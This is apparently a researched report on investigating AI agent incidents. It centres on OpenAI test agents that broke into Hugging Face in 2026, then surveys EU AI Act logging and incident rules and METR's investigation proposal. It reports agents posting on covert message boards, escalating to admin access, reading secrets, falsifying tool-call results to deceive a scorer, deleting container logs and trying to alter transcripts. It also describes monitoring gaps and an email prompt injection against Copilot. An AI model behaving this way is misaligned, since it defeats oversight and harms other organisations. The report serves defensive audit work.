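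On 27 June, OpenAI came closest to preventing the attack. Its responders traced the network scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. But OpenAI acknowledges that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of its incident response at the time. The security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day.

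The company therefore already had the information about the first board nine days before the rebuild, but people lost it in a handoff, as agents also do. An alert record listing what responders found, as well as whether they stopped the run, would have given the second team a reason to look for messages.

An incident can continue for hours after an alert, so operators who measure only the time to detection would miss part of the delay. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine.

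All of the security alerts in June and July came from side effects: a scan, an outage, and unusual account activity. None came from the content of the agents' messages, although many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI has since extended monitoring of agents' written reasoning to its training and testing. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

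That is plausible, given how explicit the reasoning was. But the estimate is OpenAI's own, and a monitor developed after an incident will usually do better on that incident than on the next one. In October 2026, METR reported that two outside researchers had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system during three weeks of testing. The alert of 27 June also shows that detection helps little if nobody acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

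### How the two companies' investigations met

Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in described the attacker as an autonomous system running on an unknown model. The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

Three matches revealed the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that its agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It also reported finding the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account during its own investigation.

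These values were all logged for reasons other than linking two companies' records. Trace identifiers are meant for that, but an agent that leaves by an unapproved route has no reason to attach one. Investigators then have to rely on whatever other values both companies happened to keep, so an audit trail should include such values. Two companies could compare hashes of credentials without revealing the credentials, because credentials are usually too long and random to guess.

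Hugging Face's records contained the network name of OpenAI's package service, a clue to who operated the agents. But the two companies did not connect their investigations until 20 July, a week after the lockout. The attack was over before that week began, but OpenAI could have stopped its remaining agents before they compromised its own systems on 19 July.

Identity was also a problem inside OpenAI, where many workloads logged in to the package service with the same credential by design. If a service identifies users by credential, its access log will show all of those workloads as one user, so it can't show which agent wrote a message. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads during the July rebuild. Investigators of the second board still had to identify its authors from their transcripts and the names the agents had given themselves.

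A self-chosen name is weak evidence of who wrote a message, because any agent can write under any name. On 13 July, agents using 19 different names began signing messages cryptographically, apparently because they too needed stronger evidence. By the end of the day they had signed 429 messages, well under 1% of the total.

### From 30% of the activity to more than 90%

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not know how much of the activity these transcripts covered.

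Investigators used the message board as a second record to check how complete the 285 transcripts were. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

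For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple search for the board's address, some of which the team already had. With about 1,300 transcripts in all, the investigators traced 93 of 100 newly sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely author. Given the sample size, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their final set held a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

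Most of the rest was missing for two reasons. Some transcripts ended while their agents were still running. Others had gaps because a container, the isolated environment in which an agent works, had reset to an earlier state, erasing the recent history. The investigators put the loss from these resets at 3 to 4%.

The board held a copy of the agents' messages that was independent of the transcripts, which made it possible to estimate the transcripts' coverage. This method can't measure activity that never produced a message.

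The additional transcripts changed the findings considerably. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. On the third, they could follow large joint projects from one agent to the next, and they found falsified entries that an earlier search for deception had missed. They also realised that PHASEONE, which appeared throughout the messages and which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

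Searching for signs of intrusion is a reasonable way to choose transcripts quickly, but it probably favours agents that carried out the break-in over those that planned or supported it. Anyone who gives an auditor selected logs should therefore state how they chose them. The auditor should also check the selection against a record from another source, as this team did.

### The price of each missing field

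The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They found places where an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed that the entries in between were evenly spaced.

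If an agent saw the time 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:10 at entry 300, entry 250 would get an estimated time of 10:05. But if entry 201 was a program that ran for nine minutes, entry 250 actually happened at about 10:09:30, four and a half minutes later than estimated.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tended to occur close together, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without any. Many agents had seen the time only because they had internet access that OpenAI did not intend, so their actions would have been harder to date if the isolation had worked better.

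An error of 12 seconds hardly matters in an incident that lasts days. Agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and got into its systems on 11 July, and no plausible error could reverse that order. But in the invoice case, the second converter's figure came only four seconds before the payment, so an investigator with times this rough could not tell which came first. A timestamp is one of the smallest fields to add, at only a few bytes per action.

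Hugging Face could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning, and inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning, concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. They could produce the answer the test asked for, but wrongly expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool the program.

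OpenAI, which also had access to the agents' reasoning, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Both motives occurred, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis, but it matters because the remedies differ. Moving the solutions elsewhere would do little to deter agents that are looking for the scoring rules. The investigators' reading is more convincing because, although a model's reasoning can omit what influenced it, many agents here stated the same purpose and acted on it.

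Anthropic and Meta have also reported smaller incidents, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic assessed four in September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide their actions.

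In such a case, the prompt contains a false statement, so an auditor who had only the prompt and the list of actions might conclude that the agent had attacked a simulated target, as instructed. To see the error, the auditor also needs the network settings that were in force.

### False entries in genuine transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, so the command or result shown did not match what really ran. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents' reasoning shows that the falsified calls were meant to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found little sign that they were meant to mislead people.

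The investigators expect the true number to be somewhat higher. Their search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the board, and subtle falsification would be harder to find than obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents went much further undetected, because they would then have expected to see some cases of intermediate severity. The argument is sensible but would be weaker for agents better at hiding their work.

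OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with this finding. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the outside investigators report altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. One possible explanation is that nobody changed the stored log, and it accurately recorded a false result.

Tamper-evident storage would not have exposed such entries, because they were already false when the system saved them. Finding them requires a second record of what the computer actually ran, made outside the agent's control.

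Separate storage did help against another kind of tampering. Some agents edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI kept the real transcripts elsewhere, and the investigators found no sign that agents had changed those. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure. Agents had spent days looking for ways to alter the July transcripts, which is good evidence for that view.

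### Messages outside the approved channel

OpenAI gives its models an official tool for working with one another. A complete log of that tool would have contained none of the 70,000 messages, because the agents communicated through a service that wasn't designed for conversation. The specifications for logging handoffs have the same limitation, so a log without messages doesn't prove that agents did not communicate.

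The messages survived because the package service stored them along with its ordinary data. OpenAI's copy of this data contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents tended to start their messages with the same two letters, which narrowed the search to about 1.2 million entries. Most of those were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. If the agents had used a different opening each time, separating messages from other data would have been much harder.

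The copy was imperfect evidence because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator rights and could have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw attempts to do so but no successes, and they think significant changes are unlikely. They could also learn little about how the earlier boards had worked, because they saw only one transcript from before the service's rebuild on 6 July, which showed an agent discovering an earlier board.

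OpenAI estimates that this one board held at least 95% of the unapproved messages on the package service. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, including Hugging Face itself, but the investigators' searches suggest that this was a small minority of the traffic. In a letter dated 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks.

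Wijk and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Operators can't list every possible channel in advance, but they can record what agents write to any shared system and look for text that other agents later read. In July, that would have meant logging writes to the package service by agents that were only supposed to download from it.

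### How well the AI analysts performed

The outside investigators could not have read the 1,300 transcripts themselves, since many ran to several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents of their own. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Wijk and colleagues judge that a comparable investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without the agents.

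However, the analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one incident, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the team to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was how "very credulous" the AI analysis was.

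Accepting an attacker's justification is an especially dangerous error in an audit because the analyst's account will still be fluent and plausible. A reader without the original transcript is unlikely to notice the error, whereas omitted data may leave an obvious gap.

The analysts were most reliable when someone could check their answers. A person could verify a claim that a certain action wrote a certain message by opening the transcript at that point, and the team could test estimated times against known ones. Open-ended judgements were much less reliable. For example, a classifier could not consistently distinguish attempts to deceive the scorer from attempts to alter transcripts, so the team combined the two categories in its charts. A company could require its analysts to cite the exact log entry behind every claim, and could treat uncited summaries as leads to check.

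Benchmark scores for failure attribution offer limited guidance here because those benchmarks trace each failure to one agent and one step, while hundreds of agents contributed to this attack. There is also no verified account of the attack to check the analysts' findings against. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but nobody has measured the difference.

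GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack it was analyzing. The investigators did not see it lie in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught a lie. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the analysts this time but thinks this will probably change with future models.

Hugging Face avoided this conflict by using GLM-5.2, but only because the commercial models had refused the work. A model from another developer is less likely to favour the agents under investigation, but it may still share some of their blind spots, because models from different companies often make the same errors. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for its analysts, so the two investigations don't show which model was more accurate. An investigator could have analysts from two developers examine the same sample of transcripts, then read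 the cases where they disagree.

### Disputed access

OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. The team could examine transcripts only at OpenAI's offices and had to answer seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from the last week of that period. The team could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty.

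Critics argue that the investigation was too narrow. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that it covered only a small part of the events, and arguably not the most important one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that investigators get access to nuclear and aviation systems even though the makers of those systems also have trade secrets. Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had withheld information from the team. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents.

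The investigators address part of this criticism in their report. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They admit that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. OpenAI told The Indian Express that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

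The reply reasonably defends the team's conclusions about the week it studied, and it is unusually candid about the pressure. It can't resolve the complaint about scope, because a report with no important deletions may still leave out events that investigators were not allowed to examine. According to The Decoder, METR published a proposal just before the investigation for companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. The proposal included questions that OpenAI's terms left out, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

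The team's access to data improved during the investigation, and measuring how complete the transcripts were seems to have helped. On 3 August, the team asked for broader data but offered to continue without it. OpenAI chose to continue because collecting more would take substantial time. After both sides established that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, OpenAI assembled the larger set and invited the team back.

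It did not extend the period under study to include the compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, which Shlegeris thinks is probably more important for judging the incident's severity. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events.

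## What the law requires and what deployed systems record

The outside investigators of the July attack could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. The European Union's AI Act partly removes the need for such consent by requiring logs, incident reports and cooperation with regulators. But its logging rules do not apply until December 2027, cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and do not mention messages between agents. Some companies may already record more than the Act will require, but researchers have seen very few of their logs.

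### Which agents the Act covers

The Act regulates AI systems and has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent that plans, uses tools and acts on outside systems meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The model inside the agent is subject to separate rules, which often apply to a different company. A *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds agents for its own use can be both.

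Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens job applications or assesses creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that only processes invoices normally isn't. The company that overspent on the 48,000-euro invoice would therefore have had no duty under the Act to log the run.

Suppose a recruitment pipeline has a reader agent that extracts each applicant's work history, a ranking agent that scores it, and a writer agent that sends rejections. The reader agent omits one applicant's most recent job, so the applicant gets a low score and is rejected.

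### What a high-risk system must log

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and unplanned changes to the system, and support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use.

The article lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For a recruitment pipeline, which has no such list, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises providers to work out what to record from the system's purpose and their own risk assessment, and suggests unique identifiers for datasets and runs.

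The best support in the text for recording versions is the duty to identify a *substantial modification*, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's purpose or compliance. A log probably couldn't reveal such a change without the versions of the models, prompts and tools. Nannini and colleagues would also save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, because a provider without them can't distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. Saving snapshots is sensible engineering, but Article 12 doesn't mention it.

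It also does not require tamper-evident storage or a recorder outside the agent's control. An operator could meet its wording with a log that the agent writes and an administrator can edit. A log built from agents' reports may be wrong even if nobody edits it. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

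### Six months of logs

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

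Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events throughout its lifetime, but the logs themselves must be kept for at least six months. If the recruitment pipeline rejected an applicant in January and the applicant complained in September, the log might be gone. The recruiter would still have to show that six months was a suitable period, which could be difficult if applicants have longer than that to bring a discrimination claim.

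Deployers may also lose access to logs that a vendor controls. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that a system often outlasts the customer's contract with the hosting company. A deployer should therefore arrange to export its logs before the contract ends.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
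| Monitor the system after sale (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

The 2027 dates apply to uses the Act lists by name, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the original dates, which were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Nannini and colleagues had concluded in April that providers could not lawfully sell high-risk agents whose changes in behaviour nobody can trace. Since the amendment, that conclusion applies only from December 2027.

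Even then, many existing systems will be exempt, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type of system without the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment pipeline launched in November 2027 could run for years without the logs required of newer systems. But agents' prompts, tools and models change often, and a provider would need a record of those changes to show that the design had not changed significantly.

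### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The recruitment error might count if it amounted to unlawful discrimination, but the invoice error would not.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Because these periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident,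 a company that monitors its agents poorly and learns of an incident late also gets a later deadline.

The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Replaying a run on a copy should be safe, but changing the reader's prompt in the live pipeline might not be. It is less clear whether a routine update would break the rule, because the ban is on investigations that alter the system. Saving the full configuration before any change avoids the question.

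artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the reporting duty applies. That leaves a puzzle, because the duty covers high-risk systems and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the part of the Act that the amendment postponed, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. A provider could argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. A cautious one would report anyway.

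The duty also covers only systems on the EU market, so it would not apply to an unreleased model in internal testing, such as the one behind most of the July attack. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, in a chapter that has applied since August 2025.

The amendment gives the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for enforcement where one company developed both the model and the system built on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and critical infrastructure. The office doesn't need the company's permission to enter premises, copy records, question staff, appoint outside experts or order the company to keep data. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers go well beyond what the July investigators had. But the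 office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act, so the public isn't guaranteed an account of what happened, and an order to keep data can't recover messages that were never logged.

### Messages between agents

In the recruitment pipeline, the error entered when the reading agent passed an incomplete history to the ranking agent. A log with only the original CV and the final rejection would not show this. Whether the Act requires a record of the handoff depends on what the provider treats as a relevant event. The provider should log errors between agents if its risk assessment covers them, but if the assessment treats the pipeline as one system with an input and an output, Article 12 does not explicitly require a different approach.

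When the reader and the ranking agent come from different companies, each company keeps only the logs it controls, and the articles on logging do not set a common identifier for connecting those logs. The closest provision is in the European Commission's *Article 72*, which requires a provider's monitoring to include an analysis of interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which could make this requirement more specific.

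Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) find the same weakness in the incident rules. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, they object that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes each incident involves one system and one event. In one of their examples, pricing programs in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone arranging it. Each program might pass an inspection on its own. In another example, an attacker split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, so that no single task would clearly have been reportable.

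The criticism applies more to the draft guidance than to the Act, whose definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly. A provider could still miss a joint failure if it looked only at its own agent. The guidance could address this, but it is late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission opened a consultation on a draft that September, according to its *AI Act* (2025) notice. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

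*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that when people and AI systems work together, ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are insufficient for compliance, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This explanation fits the invoice case well, but the paper's reading of the law is ambitious because Article 12 leaves so much to the provider.

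Technical standards could settle some of these questions. A company that follows an officially recognised EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Two of the drafts concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 covers recording events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard, covers logging along with transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues worked from drafts dated January 2026, when prEN 18229-1 had not reached public consultation, and confidentiality rules prevented them from describing its clauses. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Until the texts are public, outsiders can't check whether either standard requires a record of handoffs.

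### The case for keeping less

Full transcripts would help investigators most, but there are strong reasons not to keep them. The recruitment pipeline's transcripts contain every applicant's CV and perhaps details of an illness that someone mentioned in a cover letter. They also contain the company's prompts and scoring rules, which it may regard as trade secrets, and any password that an agent used.

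A company with 10,000 runs a day would have about 1.8 million transcripts after six months, and hardly any of them would ever help an investigation. The applicants bear most of the risk of a leak, although they did not choose the logging policy and may not know that agents read their applications.

A large archive also attracts attackers. METR, which holds confidential information from several AI companies, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later, in a second incident, probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company with millions of transcripts would be a more attractive target than METR.

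Another risk is that an AI analyst with access to the whole archive might follow malicious instructions in it, since a complete transcript preserves them word for word. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how security testers got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal sensitive user data by putting such instructions in an email.

Another, less sympathetic reason for companies to limit logging is that regulators and opponents in court can demand any records that exist. Voluntary logging therefore puts careful companies at a disadvantage to careless ones, because their logs can be used against them. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, but not necessarily for requiring companies to log full text.

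### What privacy protections cost an investigator

Operators don't have to choose between keeping everything and keeping nothing, but each way of reducing the risk takes something from an investigator.

| Protection | What it reduces | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | Personal details in a leak | Details that later prove important, and exact replay |
| Hashes in place of text | Nearly all readable content in the log | The ability to read or search messages |
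| Tiered retention | The amount of text at risk at any time | The text of any run that someone questions late |
| Restricted access | Misuse by staff and analysts | Time, and independence from whoever grants access |

Redaction works best when the program replaces each name with a consistent code, so that an investigator can still follow one applicant through the pipeline. But if the reader dropped a job because it misread the employer's name, redacting employers' names would hide the cause. Redaction also makes replay less reliable, because an agent that receives a code instead of a name may behave differently than it did in the original run.

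In the TraceElephant tests, removing the inputs to each step made the decisive step much harder to find, even though every output was still readable. Logging only hashes removes more information, because an investigator can read neither the inputs nor the outputs.

With tiered retention, the operator deletes full text after a few weeks and keeps short, structured records for years. Whether the full text is still available for an investigation depends on how quickly people notice the problem. OpenAI noticed each of its agents' episodes within about two weeks, so 30 days would have been long enough if someone had stopped the deletion at once, but it would be too short for the applicant who complains in September. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs, so a company that deletes text after 30 days would have to show that the text was never part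 of those logs.

Restricting access preserves the most evidence but doesn't make the archive smaller. It can also leave outsiders dependent on the company under investigation, as the July team was.

How much these losses matter depends on the failure. The invoice investigator answered all nine queries from structured fields without reading any messages, and the only personal detail in the records was a clerk's code. For most business pipelines, keeping structured records for a long time and access-restricted text for a short time seems a good compromise. The July case was different because the agents' motives appeared only in their written reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that existing incident reporting is inadequate because it relies largely on public information, which excludes reasoning and browsing history. Agents that can do serious damage therefore justify keeping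 the text longer and protecting it better.

### Studies of current practice

The June 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* found that agent systems rarely report tamper-evident traces. It started with 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until nothing new met its criteria. This produced 71 works, of which 51 were peer-reviewed papers, 17 were preprints and three were standards or specifications.

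The survey reports several limits of its method. A different starting set could have led to different works, and nobody outside the team checked the classifications. Preprints were also concentrated in the areas closest to audit trails, such as monitoring and runtime controls. A more basic limit is that the survey covers only published descriptions. Researchers have little reason to sign a prototype's logs, and a bank that signs its logs has little reason to publish a paper about it. So although the finding is good evidence about researchers' priorities, it is weak evidence about companies' systems.

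In their own review, Nian and colleagues similarly found that only two of the approaches they compared protected records against undetected changes. They also scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, which they treat as a lower bound and as a sign that projects often lack the basic security a trustworthy record needs.

The link to auditability is indirect. A flaw that lets an intruder take over an agent could also let them falsify its log, but the number of flaws in a project doesn't determine how complete its records are. The count of about 103 flaws per project is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of each project and the severity of each flaw. The paper acknowledges that a scan of code can't establish what a particular run recorded. For example, two companies could install the same project, and one of them could switch the logging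 off.

Published figures on commercial products mostly cover disclosure. Nannini and colleagues report that in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents compiled by researchers, fewer than 20% of developers disclose a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% report an outside safety evaluation. Neither figure measures logging. A developer could keep excellent records without publishing anything about them, though customers would then have no way to know.

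*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), says that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy, but many can't prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It adds that, as evidence of human oversight, companies present an organisational chart instead of a named reviewer and a record of what that person did. The article offers professional opinion and gives no figures, but its account is plausible, and neither a code scan nor a survey of papers can test whether companies are able to retrieve their logs.

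The best evidence from inside AI developers comes from METR. For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information about the agents they used internally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 documented incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates such incidents on how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it tried to deceive, which includes erasing evidence. These companies evidently had records good enough to identify some misbehaviour, but the 44 cases don't show how much went undetected. Four leading AI developers are also a poor guide to what an ordinary company that runs agents records.

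### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed a standard way to investigate such events. Companies would log every incident in which an agent seriously defied human intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, the investigations of the worst incidents.

METR wants investigators to establish what happened and why the model was inclined to behave that way. The table lists METR's main questions and the records needed to answer each one.

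| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Which models and safeguards were involved? | Model versions, configurations and constraint results |
| How did the agent's reasoning develop? | Complete transcripts with written reasoning |
| Did agents work together or deceive people? | Messages in every shared system, and a separate record of what really ran |
| Would the agent have gone further? | A working copy of the model and its environment |
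| Did training reward this behaviour? | Transcripts and scores from training |
| Will the planned remedy work? | The model as it was before the remedy |

A good audit trail would cover the first three rows. The last three need material that only the model's developer has, so a company using another developer's model could investigate its own pipeline thoroughly and still not learn why the agent misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR also asks for interviews with staff and permission to search training data with AI classifiers. The most thorough investigations would include retraining a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

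Some of this was hard to obtain in the July investigation. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the agents and withdrew it from research use. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, saw no good reason to keep OpenAI's own researchers away from the model permanently. Withdrawing a model that has just attacked another company is a reasonable first response, but it prevents anyone from testing what the model would have done in a slightly different situation. OpenAI could presumably restore the model under controlled conditions, since it encrypted the model rather than deleting it.

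METR's plan would cover many more events than Article 73. If an agent escaped its test environment and harmed nobody, the escape would qualify for METR's log but would not legally be a serious incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that aviation and healthcare already collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents. Analysts can look for patterns across these reports.

The obvious weakness is that companies would take part voluntarily. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and might reveal training methods that a company wants to protect. METR is also likely to be considered for this work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its list of questions is still persuasive. The AI Office's new powers cover several of the same items, including staff interviews, access to systems and outside experts, and a regulator could use METR's list to decide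 what to ask for.

### Testing whether the records exist

From December 2027, the Act will require providers and deployers of new high-risk systems to have logs and keep them. None of the studies above checked whether ordinary companies do either. Public code shows what a program can record but not which settings a company chose, and a company that doesn't mention its logs may still have them. Nobody has measured how closely logging in private pipelines matches what the Act will require.

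An auditor could measure what share of its runs a single company can reconstruct. They would pick 20 runs at random from five months earlier and give staff a day to report, for each run, which agents took part, which versions they used, what they passed to one another, and who authorised the result. If staff could do this for all 20, the auditor could be 95% confident that the company can reconstruct at least 86% of its runs from that period. The auditor would need to draw the sample from an outside list, such as the emails that reached applicants, because a run that nobody logged can't appear in a sample taken from the log.
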